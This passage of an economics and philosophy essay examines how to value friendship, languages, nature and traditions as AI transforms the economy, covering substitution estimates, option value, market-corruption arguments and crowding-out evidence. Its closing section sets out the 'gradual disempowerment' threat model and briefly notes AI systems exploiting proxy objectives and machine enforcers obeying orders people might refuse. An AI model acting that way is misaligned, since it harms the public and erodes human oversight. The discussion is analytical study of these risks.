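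Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, collected 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay for ecosystem services (benefits such as clean air, flood protection and places to walk) from 396 contingent valuation studies in 74 countries. Where incomes were 1% higher, willingness to pay was about 0.59% higher. In the model, a 1% rise in consumption raises the shadow price of a fixed $E$ by $1/s$ per cent, so this implies that $s$ is about 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.38 to 2.22. Using data showing that GDP per head had grown by 1.8% a year while ecosystem services had declined by about 1% a year, they concluded that the value of ecosystem services rises by about 1.7% a year relative to market goods.

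On this evidence, market goods are on average a fairly good substitute for what nature provides, but Drupp and colleagues found that this varies. For the spiritual and religious value of nature, the implied $s$ is about 1.15, and because this is based on only 57 estimates, it could well be below 1. For the richest quarter of the sample, $s$ is about 0.5. That would be important if AI made everyone that rich, but I would not put much weight on the figure.

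 The margin of error is wide, and the richer and poorer halves of the sample gave almost identical results.

The average also comes mainly from small projects, such as protecting one forest or cleaning one river. A sensible reading is that substitution is easy for small losses and gets harder as losses grow, but a model with a constant $s$ rules that out. Taken literally, with equal weights, an $s$ of 1.7 implies that about 5.4 times as many material goods would fully compensate people for losing every ecosystem on Earth, which is not credible.

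Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems*, propose that governments assume willingness to pay rises in proportion to income ($s = 1$). This is a compromise between survey results and the lower values of $s$ that some experts use. If incomes grow by 2% a year and the discount rate is 2%, this assumption raises the present value of a century of ecosystem services by 131%, even if nature does not decline.

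None of these works estimates $s$ for friendship, a language or the arts. Drupp and colleagues use "cultural services" to mean the beauty, recreation and spiritual meaning that people find in nature, and they leave out even people's sense of place. Applying 0.5 or 1.7 to friendship is therefore a guess. Economists could estimate $s$ for theatres and museums by comparing respondents' incomes with their answers to existing surveys, but they couldn't do this for friendships that people refuse to price.

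Friendship also differs from nature in that people can make more of it. Drupp and colleagues point out that when people get richer and want more television, firms make more of it, but the supply of nature does not rise with demand. Firms cannot make friendships either, but if AI let people work shorter hours on the same income, they could spend the extra time with friends, and $E$ would rise along with $C$.

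### Keeping the option open

A society that doesn't know $s$ may still have good reason to avoid losses it cannot reverse. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own when people expect to learn more later. This holds even if no one is especially averse to risk.

Suppose a district is deciding whether to close its last school that teaches in a minority language and give the pupils AI tutors in the majority language. Over the next decade, keeping the school open would cost $10 million more than the benefits it brings. By the end of the decade, the district will know how much people value having a community that speaks the language. There is a 40% chance that keeping the school for a second decade will be worth $60 million more than it costs, and a 60% chance that it will be worth $50 million less than it costs.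 If the school closes, the teachers leave and the children grow up speaking another language, so it can never reopen.

If the district had to commit itself now to both decades, the expected result, ignoring interest, would be a loss:

$$-10 + 0.4 \times 60 - 0.6 \times 50 = -\$16 \text{ million}$$

Closing the school yields zero, so closing looks better. But the district can keep the school for one decade and then close it if the news is bad:

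$$-10 + 0.4 \times 60 + 0.6 \times 0 = +\$14 \text{ million}$$

Keeping the school open for now is the best choice, because being able to wait for the news is worth $24 million and costs $10 million.

The argument fails if either of its main assumptions is false. If the district would learn nothing by waiting, it should close the school now. It should also close it now if it could reopen it later for $5 million, because closing now and reopening after good news would be worth $0.4 \times 55 = \$22$ million. Many losses from AI may be reversible in this way. For example, a firm that replaces its receptionists can hire new ones. But a community cannot easily recover a language that its children never learned. Delaying the adoption of an AI system can also be irreversible, if patients die for lack of a treatment as a result.

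The district also needs probabilities, which it may have no good way to estimate. The safe minimum standard, which the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed in the 1950s, avoids this problem. Under this rule, a society keeps enough of a good for it to survive, unless the cost is unacceptably high. For a species, that means a population large enough to reproduce. For a language, it might mean enough families in one place for children to use it outside the home. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to let the good disappear, but it doesn't define an unacceptable cost, which is often what people disagree about.

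A version of the model with a threshold supports paying special attention to goods that are close to disappearing. Drupp and colleagues discuss a case in which people need some minimum amount of the non-market good, $\bar{E}$:

$$g_P = \frac{1}{s}\left[g_C - g_E\,\frac{E}{E-\bar{E}}\right]$$

Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, $E$ shrinks by 1% and $s$ is 1.7. With no minimum, the shadow price rises by about 1.8% a year. If $E$ is only 20% above the minimum, the last fraction equals 6 and the shadow price rises by about 4.7% a year, and faster as $E$ gets closer to the minimum. An estimate of a language's value made when it had many speakers could therefore be far too low once it has few.

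### Do people adapt?

These calculations treat people's tastes as fixed, but tastes change and people invent new things to enjoy. Most people who grew up with recorded music probably don't miss the evenings when families had to make their own. Someone whose village choir closes may find friends online who share a much rarer interest. If people always find such replacements, we may have little reason to worry about losing today's culture.

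Two claims here need different tests. One is that new goods serve the same purposes as the old ones. People's use of a new good is some evidence for this, but it isn't enough. Students in the TikTok experiment used the app even though the average user would have paid to have everyone quit. A better test is whether people who know the old good and the new one would choose the new one both individually and as a group.

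The other claim is that people stop minding the loss. If people fully adapted to eating alone, those who always do so should rate their lives about as highly as everyone else, but in the Gallup surveys they rated them clearly lower. This is some evidence against complete adaptation, though people who are less satisfied with their lives may be more likely to eat alone, and a single survey cannot show how someone feels after eating alone for twenty years.

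Even if people adapted completely, it would be unclear whether greater wealth had made up for the loss. Suppose people lose half of a non-market good, and the weight they place on it then falls from one-half to one-tenth. If $s$ is 0.5, a 12.5% rise in consumption would fully compensate them by their new tastes, but no increase would be enough by their old ones. Solow's principle is about whether later generations are well off, which favours using the new tastes, since those generations live with the result. But Amartya Sen has argued that people deprived for a long time often learn to want little, so their contentment is weak evidence that they lack nothing. For example, a child who grows up with hardly any friends may not miss having them but still have a worse life.

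The argument that people will adapt is more convincing for particular songs, customs and styles than for close relationships. Each generation already replaces much of its parents' culture with its own, often happily. It is much harder to think of a society that did without friendship and was no worse off.

Adaptation also complicates the district's decision about its school. If the school closes, few adults in the next decade will know what it offered. A survey then would probably find little demand for it, whether or not closing it had been a mistake.

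## Does putting a price on a good change it?

Surveys and travel cost studies assume that putting a price on a good doesn't change it, which is true of a walk in a park but not of some other goods. Sandel (2013), in *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, argues that paying for a friendship dissolves it, whereas a bought kidney still works if it is a good match. Anyone who objects to selling kidneys therefore needs a reason other than damage to the kidney.

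Whether payment changes a good matters for the AI transition because many ways of protecting non-market goods involve paying for them. Paying the singers might save a village choir that is dying out only because nobody has time for it, but it might also end the choir if payment changes what the singing means to them.

### Reasons to keep things off the market

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer argued that each social good has its own standard for who should get it. Medical care should go to the sick and honours to people who have earned them. He didn't mind some people having more money than others so long as it bought only ordinary commodities, but he objected when wealth also brought power, honours or exemption from duties. One of his examples is the American draft law of 1863, which let drafted men pay $300 to avoid fighting in the Civil War. If AI made a few people enormously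 rich, Walzer would worry mainly about whether their money could also buy things like power and honours.

The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin proposed in 1987 that some things should be "market-inalienable", meaning that people may give them away but not sell them. She thought that some things, such as a person's body and close relationships, are so much a part of who that person is that treating them as tradable property misrepresents human life. But she also thought that banning such sales creates a "double bind". Selling something so personal may degrade a poor woman, but a ban takes away income she needs. Radin was therefore willing to accept regulated sales in some cases.

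Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They use a hammer, respect a colleague, admire a painting and love a child. In her view, market norms suit things that people merely use. A café customer owes the owner only the bill and can go elsewhere if the coffee is bad, but people who all treated each other that way would hardly be a family.

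Debra Satz relies less on what goods mean in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010). She asks whether the people in a market understand what they are agreeing to, whether some of them are desperate, and whether the market does severe harm to them or to society, particularly by making it harder for people to deal with each other as equals. By her test, a kidney market with destitute and badly informed sellers is clearly objectionable, but one without those features might not be. The test is also easy to apply to new products. Someone without a theory of friendship could use it to object to a firm that sells AI companions to lonely teenagers.

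### Sandel's corruption argument

Sandel separates objections about fairness from objections about corruption, using a market in children as an example. Such a market would be unfair because poorer parents could not afford to adopt, or could afford only the children nobody else wanted. It would be corrupting because putting a price on children fails to respect their dignity and erodes the norm that parents love their children unconditionally. Making everyone equally rich would remove the unfairness but not the corruption. *The moral limits of markets* (2012), also by Sandel, applies the idea to votes. Many people never use their votes, so letting them sell to someone who cares more about voting might be economically efficient, yet democracies forbid it.

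The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Some goods have an appropriate way of being valued. Parents, for example, should love their children unconditionally.
2. Buying and selling such a good involves valuing it in a lower way, or leads people to do so.
3. Treating a good according to a lower norm than it deserves corrupts it.
4. A society has reason to avoid corrupting goods that are worth caring about.
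5. A society therefore has reason not to let people sell these goods, even if the buyer and seller agree freely and both gain.

Step 3 is close to Sandel's definition of corruption, which the Independent Institute quotes in a critical review of his 2012 book. The conclusion gives a reason that other reasons may outweigh, so it doesn't settle which sales a government should ban.

Someone who thinks that values are just preferences will reject step 1. Sandel answers that laws can't avoid taking a position. If the human body is sacred, then even donating a kidney is wrong. If selling organs treats the body as a collection of spare parts, then people may donate kidneys but not sell them. If people own their bodies, they may do either. For Sandel, a country that allows donation and bans sales has adopted the second view, whether or not its legislators meant to. But Satz could defend the same law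 on the grounds that the likely sellers are desperate, so the choice among these views of the body may be easier to avoid than Sandel suggests.

Most of the dispute is about step 2, which combines a claim about what a sale means with a claim about what it causes. Philosophers have mostly argued about the meaning, and experiments can test the effects.

### Refusing to name a price

Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of why some goods resist comparison with money. Goods are incommensurable when their worth cannot be measured on a common scale, and Raz proposed a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a woman could become a nurse or a violinist and thinks neither life would be better. If the two were equal, an extra $100 a year for nurses would make nursing the better choice. If the extra money does not make nursing better, the two were not equal. By contrast, the philosopher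 Ruth Chang holds, as Jonker notes, that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par".

Raz also claims that people with friends refuse even to consider trading a friend for money, and that this refusal is part of being a friend. A man who would drop his friend for $10 million, but not for less, is still willing to make the trade. The two might get on well for decades because nobody offers that much, but the friend would be right to feel that something had been missing from the friendship all along.

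Raz also does not mean that the price is infinite. Someone who valued a friend above any amount of money would have to spend their last dollar to give that friend the slightest benefit, and friends do not do this. Raz points out that people who would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month may accept a job that takes them away for a month at similar pay. The job pays them for their work, while the offer would pay them for the separation itself.

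If Raz is right, the woman who spends $600 to attend an old friend's wedding has not put a price on her friend, and economists who add up the spending on such trips cannot call the total the value of friendship.

Raz's argument applies only to relationships that depend on a refusal to trade, and few people think libraries or parks depend on such a refusal. He also thought these refusals depend on social practices, which leaves open whether a society with different practices could have something just as good.

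### Keeping what already has value

Raz's example involves exchanging a friend for money, but people can also exchange a valuable thing for a better one of the same kind. G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. Cohen was a socialist, and his conservatism is about valuable things rather than property or privilege.

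Suppose a choir sings forty songs that its members' grandparents wrote, and an AI system composes forty new ones that even the singers think are slightly better. Someone who wanted only the most musical value would switch. On Cohen's view, the singers have a reason to keep the old songs, because they value those particular songs and not only the amount of value in them. People can value a thing in this way without a personal connection to it, as a tourist might value a cathedral. They can also value something because of its relation to them, as a family might value the table where they have always eaten. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything to their wishes.

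The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay, describes this bias as not absolute. If the new songs were far better, the choir might do well to adopt them. Even so, Cohen's view is much more demanding than Solow's idea of sustainability, because it would give choir songs and old tables some of the protection that Solow reserved for places like Yosemite.

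Some philosophers think they can explain Cohen's examples without his principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who want to maximise value can count a thing's history as part of its value. The old songs would then be better than they first seemed, and the choir could keep them without giving up any value. The article grants that people may still have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote more of their value.

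Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that the reason is psychological, because people become attached to things in their lives and breaking those attachments hurts. This explains why someone might keep a worn-out armchair that has little value of its own. It also seems to make the reason less durable than Cohen's. If a language died out and nobody was still attached to it, Quigley's account would give little reason to regret the loss, but someone who valued the language for itself could still think the world had lost something. People would lose attachments in the same way as they adapted to AI.

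Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, and that traditions let people act on that wish beyond their own lifetimes. Each generation receives a practice, changes it a little and hands it on. Taking part also gives people a place in time, somewhat as a home gives them a place in the world. An AI system that sang a grandparent's songs perfectly would preserve the music but not the practice of handing it on.

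The obvious objection is that people have inherited much that was bad. Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet for centuries and could have defended it as a tradition worth keeping. Cohen can answer that his bias toward existing value doesn't protect injustice, which has no value. This answer works for foot-binding but is less helpful for a guild that kept up superb joinery while refusing to admit women. Cohen and Scheffler can both say that the guild should keep the joinery and admit women, since traditions often survive such changes.

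Someone still has to judge which parts of an inheritance are good, and the people who benefit from a custom often do the judging. Familiarity also makes things look better than they are. A sceptic might add that a mother's refusal to swap her son for a more talented boy shows how love works, not that existing things have a special claim on everyone. Despite these objections, I think Cohen's view still works as a modest tie-breaker, provided that the people a custom burdens have a real say in whether to keep it. It is much less convincing as a reason to make anyone put up with serious harm.

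### Is the meaning of payment a convention?

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* that the meaning of money and markets is a "contingent, socially constructed fact", and that selling something therefore doesn't necessarily show disrespect for it.

The economist Joel Waldfogel calculated how much people lose at Christmas by giving each other presents instead of money, and blamed the stigma attached to giving cash. Sandel replies that the stigma may be worth keeping, at least between lovers and close relatives, because it encourages people to be attentive and thoughtful. Yet guests at Chinese weddings give money in red envelopes, and the couple do not take it as a lack of care. Such attitudes can also change. In the early nineteenth century, many Americans thought life insurance was indecent because it put a price on a husband's death, but by the end of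 the century buying a policy had become part of being a good husband.

Brennan and Jaworski also argue that a society should sometimes change what a payment means. If patients die because people think selling a kidney is degrading, that attitude does great harm. According to a review of their book *Markets without Limits* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the question is what people give up by keeping the meanings they now attach to payments.

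Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, accepts that the symbols are conventional and matter less than the benefits of markets, but denies that this defeats the objection, which he takes to be about norms rather than symbols. A manager who sees his staff as tools wrongs them even if he greets them with every courtesy his culture requires. The philosopher Booth, in another reply that Jonker discusses, argues that accepting a market price for a good communicates that it is open to comparison with other things, whatever the local customs. This is close to Raz's point about friends.

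Brennan and Jaworski are right about wedding presents and life insurance, and probably about many other payments that now seem distasteful. Their argument is weaker for friendship. A society could decide that paying one's friends was polite, but someone who would leave when the payments stopped still wouldn't be a friend, because people want friends who would stay without being paid.

### Does payment drive out other motives?

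Even if payment has no fixed meaning, it might weaken people's moral or social motives, an effect known as crowding out. Richard Titmuss made the classic case in *The Gift Relationship* (1970), which compared voluntary blood donation in Britain with the partly commercial American system. He argued that paying for blood undermines the values that lead people to give it, and so reduces donations. Frey and Jegen's *Motivation Crowding Theory* (2000) says he had no serious evidence for this. Arrow and Solow both reviewed the book and saw no reason why paying more would not bring in more blood.

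Arrow replied that a market adds an option without removing any. People who want to donate blood still can, and others can now sell theirs. He also thought altruism was scarce and that societies should save it for problems prices cannot solve. Sandel disagrees. In a passage quoted in The Wilson Quarterly (2014), he suggests that people's capacity for benevolence grows with practice and that civic virtue may "atrophy with disuse".

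Crowding out can be described in ordinary economic terms. Suppose an hour of volunteering gives a woman satisfaction worth $15 to her and costs her $12 in lost leisure, so she volunteers. If being paid anything at all halves her satisfaction, then a payment of $2 leaves her with $9.50 in benefits, and she stops. A payment of $6 brings the total to $13.50, and she starts again. Frey and Jegen give a general version, which with simpler letters is:

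$$\frac{dx}{dr} = \frac{B_{xr} - C_{xr}}{C_{xx} - B_{xx}}$$

Here $x$ is how much a person helps, $r$ is the reward, and $B$ and $C$ are the benefits and costs of helping. The denominator is always positive. $C_{xr}$ is negative because a reward makes extra help less costly to give, which increases help. $B_{xr}$ is how the reward changes the satisfaction of giving extra help. Standard economics assumes it is zero, as Arrow in effect did. If it is negative and larger in magnitude than $C_{xr}$, a higher reward reduces help.

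#### The Haifa day-care centres

The most famous test involved a fine. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Twelve weeks later they dropped the fine. The average number of late pick-ups per centre each week was:

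| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that charged a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never charged a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's willingness to wait as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned it into a service with a price, cheaper than a babysitter at 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Parents may still have seen it as a service once it was free again.

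But the same pattern could have arisen without any change in motives. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They could infer from the small fine that the manager would not do anything so drastic, and they would still have known this after she withdrew it. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data cannot rule out either explanation, and only a change in motives would support Sandel.

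*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up in ten centres, again found that lateness rose after the fine was introduced, and it rose further after the fine was removed. The study also tracked individual families, and those who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness the most. The report is a short note and does not settle why the parents behaved as they did.

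In 2020 a group of legal scholars gave online respondents a version of the day-care story and got the opposite result. Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and would return to their earlier behaviour once it ended. There was little sign that the fine crowded out social motives. This is a weak reason for caution about Haifa, because people's predictions about themselves can be wrong.

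#### Nuclear waste in Switzerland

The Swiss evidence also comes from answers to a hypothetical question, although people often describe it as a vote. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports a survey from spring 1993 in a region where the government was considering a nuclear waste repository. When interviewers asked residents whether they would permit one in their community, 50.8% said yes. The interviewers then asked again, adding that parliament had decided to compensate all residents of the host community, and 24.6% said yes.

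The offers were large, ranging from 2,500 to 7,500 Swiss francs per person a year, when the median household income in the survey was 5,250 francs a month. The amount offered made no significant difference to acceptance. Frey and Jegen conclude that about a quarter of respondents turned against the repository simply because they were offered money.

The result fits the idea that compensation replaced a civic duty with a bad bargain. Some people may also have taken the money as a sign of danger, or disliked appearing to take a bribe in front of an interviewer. A private vote with real money at stake might have gone differently. The willingness to accept a repository does seem genuine, at least in surveys. Nagra reports that in a later Swiss survey it commissioned, 68% of people in the region chosen for a repository said they would accept one there.

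#### Rewards for giving blood

The best field evidence comes from blood donation, and it mostly goes against Titmuss. Macis describes a 2013 review he wrote with Nicola Lacetera and Robert Slonim, covering studies of actual donors in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina. Of the 19 rewards studied, 18 increased donations. The rewards ranged from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work, and more valuable ones had larger effects. Where researchers could check the safety of the blood, they found no sign that it had got worse.

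Only the free cholesterol test had no effect, though it had been among the most popular rewards in surveys. People's answers about rewards for giving blood were therefore a poor guide to their behavior, which weakens the evidence from the Swiss survey and the online version of the Haifa study.

Other findings give Titmuss's idea limited support. *Rewarding Altruism*, by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, reports a field experiment with nearly 100,000 people in which rewards increased blood donations overall, but people who received a reward by surprise were less likely to donate afterwards than people who received nothing. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, finds that in Argentina only the more valuable rewards brought in more blood.

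The rewards in the 2013 review also differed from the sale of blood that Titmuss opposed. Organisers did not describe them as payment, and usually gave them to anyone who turned up, whether or not they could donate. Macis suggests that donors may have seen them as tokens of appreciation. The review is strong evidence that rewards need not crowd out generosity, but weaker evidence about the effects of paying cash by the pint.

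#### Other evidence on motives

Laboratory studies suggest some conditions under which crowding out occurs. Frey and Jegen report that Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan analysed 68 experiments and found that rewards reduce people's interest in tasks they already enjoyed, especially if they expect the reward and feel that someone is using it to control them. Another group of psychologists had reviewed the older of these experiments in the 1990s and called the effect largely a myth, but they had included boring tasks, in which participants had no interest to lose.

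The size of the payment also matters. Gneezy and Rustichini gave people 50 questions from an IQ test and paid some of them for each correct answer. Those who received a tenth of a shekel per answer did worse than those offered nothing. A Swiss study of volunteers found a similar pattern. Being paid at all reduced their work by about four hours, but the hours they worked rose with the size of the payment. At the median payment, they still worked less than unpaid volunteers.

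High pay can hide the effect without removing it. *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding Out of Nonmonetary Motives* followed the same paid workers under different conditions and found that strong incentives also crowded out other motives, although a minority said their motivation had increased. An employer who sees only that output has risen may not notice that his staff now care less about the work. This could matter during the AI transition, because someone who works only for money has little reason to continue once a machine takes over the paid part.

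### When pricing damages a good

Anderson's reply to Sandel, *For-Profit Corruption* in *Boston Review*, separates goods whose value depends partly on why someone provides them from goods whose value does not. A prize is worth less if the judges award it for any reason other than merit, and a gift is valuable partly because it expresses the giver's attitude. Changing the motive damages these goods directly, which Anderson calls constitutive corruption. A patient, however, needs blood to be safe and plentiful whatever the donor's motive. Payment harms the blood supply only if it leads to worse blood, less of it or needlessly high prices. Anderson calls this instrumental corruption, and studies like those in Macis's review can test whether it happens.

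Many goods combine measurable benefits with others that are harder to measure. Anderson argues that medicine has to produce measurable improvements in health, but that it also includes trusting relationships that help patients and families cope with illness. A clinic that rushed patients to meet its targets could damage those relationships even if its results looked good. Paying a nurse does not by itself damage them, because she can need her salary and still care about her patients. Incentives can crowd out professional pride when they are badly designed, but good design can avoid this.

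The effect of a price also depends on whether anyone offers to pay it. When an economist estimates the shadow price of a youth club to help a council set its budget, nobody pays the children to be friends. The estimate could do harm if councillors came to treat it as the whole value of the club, but leaving the club out of the calculation is at least as likely to get it closed. Anderson's objection to selling a good therefore does not automatically apply to estimating what people would give up to keep it.

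The risk is greatest where people already act out of affection, duty or enjoyment, and where the payment is small or feels like an attempt to control them. It is greater still if the change is hard to undo. The parents in Haifa did not become punctual again in the four weeks after the fine ended, but that is too short a time to show the change was permanent.

A government that wants to keep a minority language alive can pay teachers, translators and theatre companies with little risk of spoiling it, since their pupils and audiences mainly need the work done well. Paying grandparents by the hour to speak the language at home would be much riskier. Some would speak it more, and a few more children might learn it. But a child values her grandmother's stories partly because she knows her grandmother wanted to tell them, and payment could make her doubt that.

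## How could competition with AI wear these values down?

A grandmother's stories can also disappear without anyone paying for them. People may stop making time for such things because those who do fall behind those who don't. A shopkeeper who closes early to eat with his family can lose customers to one who stays open, even if both would rather be at home. Since the 1990s, several writers have argued that this kind of competition eventually removes whatever doesn't help people compete. AI could make the competition much harsher, and people themselves may stop being useful in it.

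### From star colonists to fish farms

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument that was not about AI. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) responded to astronomers who expected any civilisation that spread across the galaxy to be peaceful and wise. Michael Papagiannis, for example, thought that only civilisations that gave up material growth for non-material goals would survive, so the galaxy would fill with "highly ethical and spiritual" ones. Hanson expected selection to favour civilisations that kept pursuing material growth.

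In Hanson's model, colonists settle at a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Whoever reaches an empty star first gets it, because property rights would probably be hard to enforce against travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies that prefer to stay and build something lasting fall behind those that spend all they have on launching more seeds. After enough generations, everyone at the frontier descends from colonists who expanded as fast as they could sustain, and shares their preference for doing so. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

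The conclusion requires colonies with varied values, no authority over them, no property rights in empty stars and a very long time. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe, considers voyages over much longer distances that would take only a few generations, giving selection less chance to change the settlers. Hanson (2008) also wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of personalities among humanity's descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate.

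In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered digital minds that could copy themselves and compete for work. People spend much of their time on jokes, dancing, art and friendship. Evolution may have favoured some of these habits because they were hard-to-fake signs of health or skill. If digital minds could prove their abilities more easily in other ways, the habits would use up time and resources without giving any advantage, and minds that dropped them would multiply faster. Bostrom didn't claim that this would happen, but he thought that reliably preventing it would require a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top.

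Ten years later the blogger Scott Alexander found the same pattern in ordinary life. His essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) imagines a thousand fish farms sharing a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters, none of them makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and eventually the lake is as dirty as before. Alexander argues more generally that when competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, those who sacrifice it displace the rest.

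Alexander also asked why the world wasn't already much worse. Among the reasons he gave were that people often have resources to spare and sometimes coordinate, that there are physical limits, since even a slave owner has to feed his slaves, and that firms and politicians compete partly by pleasing customers and voters. He worried that technology would weaken these protections. For example, an employer whose workers are machines has no business reason to keep anyone fed.

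Milder versions of the problem are easy to find. In *Is competition always the hero?*, Nguyen (2026) gives the example of SHEIN, a fast-fashion company that reportedly made over £2 billion in the UK in 2024, up 32%, despite many criticisms of its environmental and labour record. Firms that spend more on better practices can fail to reach the size they need to survive. Nguyen also cites an analysis of the Billboard Hot 100, in which hit songs became more alike between 1958 and 2016. But neither example shows competition eliminating anything, since some firms still make clothes carefully and the charts cover only a tiny part of the music people record and play.

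### Falling behind while getting richer

A group can lose ground to its competitors and still become much better off. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year on it. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its earnings on things it values, such as small classes in its own language and long holidays with friends, and so grows by 8%. After $t$ years its share of the total is:

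$$\text{share} = \frac{1.08^t}{1.08^t + 1.10^t}$$

After 50 years, the group that reinvests everything has 117 times its original wealth, and the other group has 47 times. The slower-growing group's share of total wealth has fallen from 50% to 29%, but its members are far richer than before.

Whether the falling share harms them depends on what they want to buy. If robots can produce more of it, its price need not rise, and the group can buy 47 times as much as before. But land is in nearly fixed supply, so its price depends on what everyone else can offer. If that price rises in line with total wealth, as it would if both groups always bid the same fraction of their wealth for land, it will be 82 times its original level after 50 years. A group with 47 times its original wealth could then afford only 57% as much land as before.

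| Years | Slower group's wealth (start = 1) | Its share of the total | Land it can afford (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 50 | 47 | 29% | 0.57 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 14% | 0.28 |
| 150 | 103,000 | 6% | 0.12 |

The supply of energy can grow more easily than that of land, but less easily than that of the goods robots make. People can build more power stations and solar panels, so a growing AI economy might not make energy scarce for a long time, but panels take up space. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that he expects the cost of almost all goods and services to fall at first. He thinks there may be a long period in which people live comfortably while the machine economy grows around them. In his view, the danger comes later, when the economy has doubled so many times that land, power or some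 other basic resource becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it.

The example exaggerates the danger in some ways. After 150 years of growth at 10%, the faster group would be 1.6 million times its original size, which may not be physically possible, and the shares stop changing once both groups stop growing. The example also assumes that the slower group's spending rises with its wealth. If the group kept spending the same amount each year as at the start, its share would never fall below about 44%. Spending on family dinners, for instance, might not rise much because a family needs only so many, although the land the family lives on could get more expensive.

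People who already own land don't have to bid for it, so a rising price does not harm them. They can still lose it if the government taxes it heavily or takes it. Duvenaud imagines a family that has opted out of the economy and lives in luxury on an acre of its own. The government, or those still in the economy, come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support perhaps millions of digital minds. The family's safety would depend on whether institutions kept protecting people who contributed nothing to them.

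### Why institutions have served people so far

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Duvenaud, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Every AI system could do what its owner asked, without any of them rebelling or seizing power, and the overall result could still be one that almost nobody wanted.

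Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can let too many of these people starve or give up. The importance of this influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

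Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Most of the American economy therefore consists of people producing things for other people. Someone in a rich city can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and the customer earns money through useful work too. If AI did all this work, workers would by default stop being paid for it and have less to spend.

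These figures measure how much people earn and spend, not how much control they have. Consumer spending could stay at 70% of GDP even if a few owners of AI companies did most of the spending, so a steady share would not mean that everyone else was doing well. Wages may also be a poor warning sign. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. If the model is right, higher pay over the next few years would not show that the worry was mistaken.

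Competition could push firms to replace people even if their managers had doubts, because a firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. A company can copy an AI system in moments, while a human expert needs years of training. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that don't apply to software. Expectations add to the pressure. A teenager who thinks machines will soon do fine joinery has less reason to spend years learning it, and a workshop has less reason to take on an apprentice. The supply of good human joiners could then shrink before machines were any better.

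Governments face similar pressures. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for taxes, labour and military service. They contrast these with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might come to resemble a rentier state. It could also replace its police and soldiers with machines, which would obey an order to fire on a crowd where people might refuse.

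Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions' incentives to drift away from what people want once the institutions no longer need them. AI systems may also be better than people at the harmful behaviour that institutions already reward, and this problem grows when developers train the systems to maximise a proxy.

The economy's need for workers has both helped and harmed non-market goods. Governments built schools partly because they needed educated workers, but paid work also takes parents away from their families. In Montreal, the need for work gave French-speaking parents a reason to choose English schools. That reason would weaken if office jobs disappeared or AI translated everything perfectly. Losing their economic role could therefore give people more time for their families and less pressure to abandon their language. They would benefit only if they still had an income and enough political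 power to protect what they cared about.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

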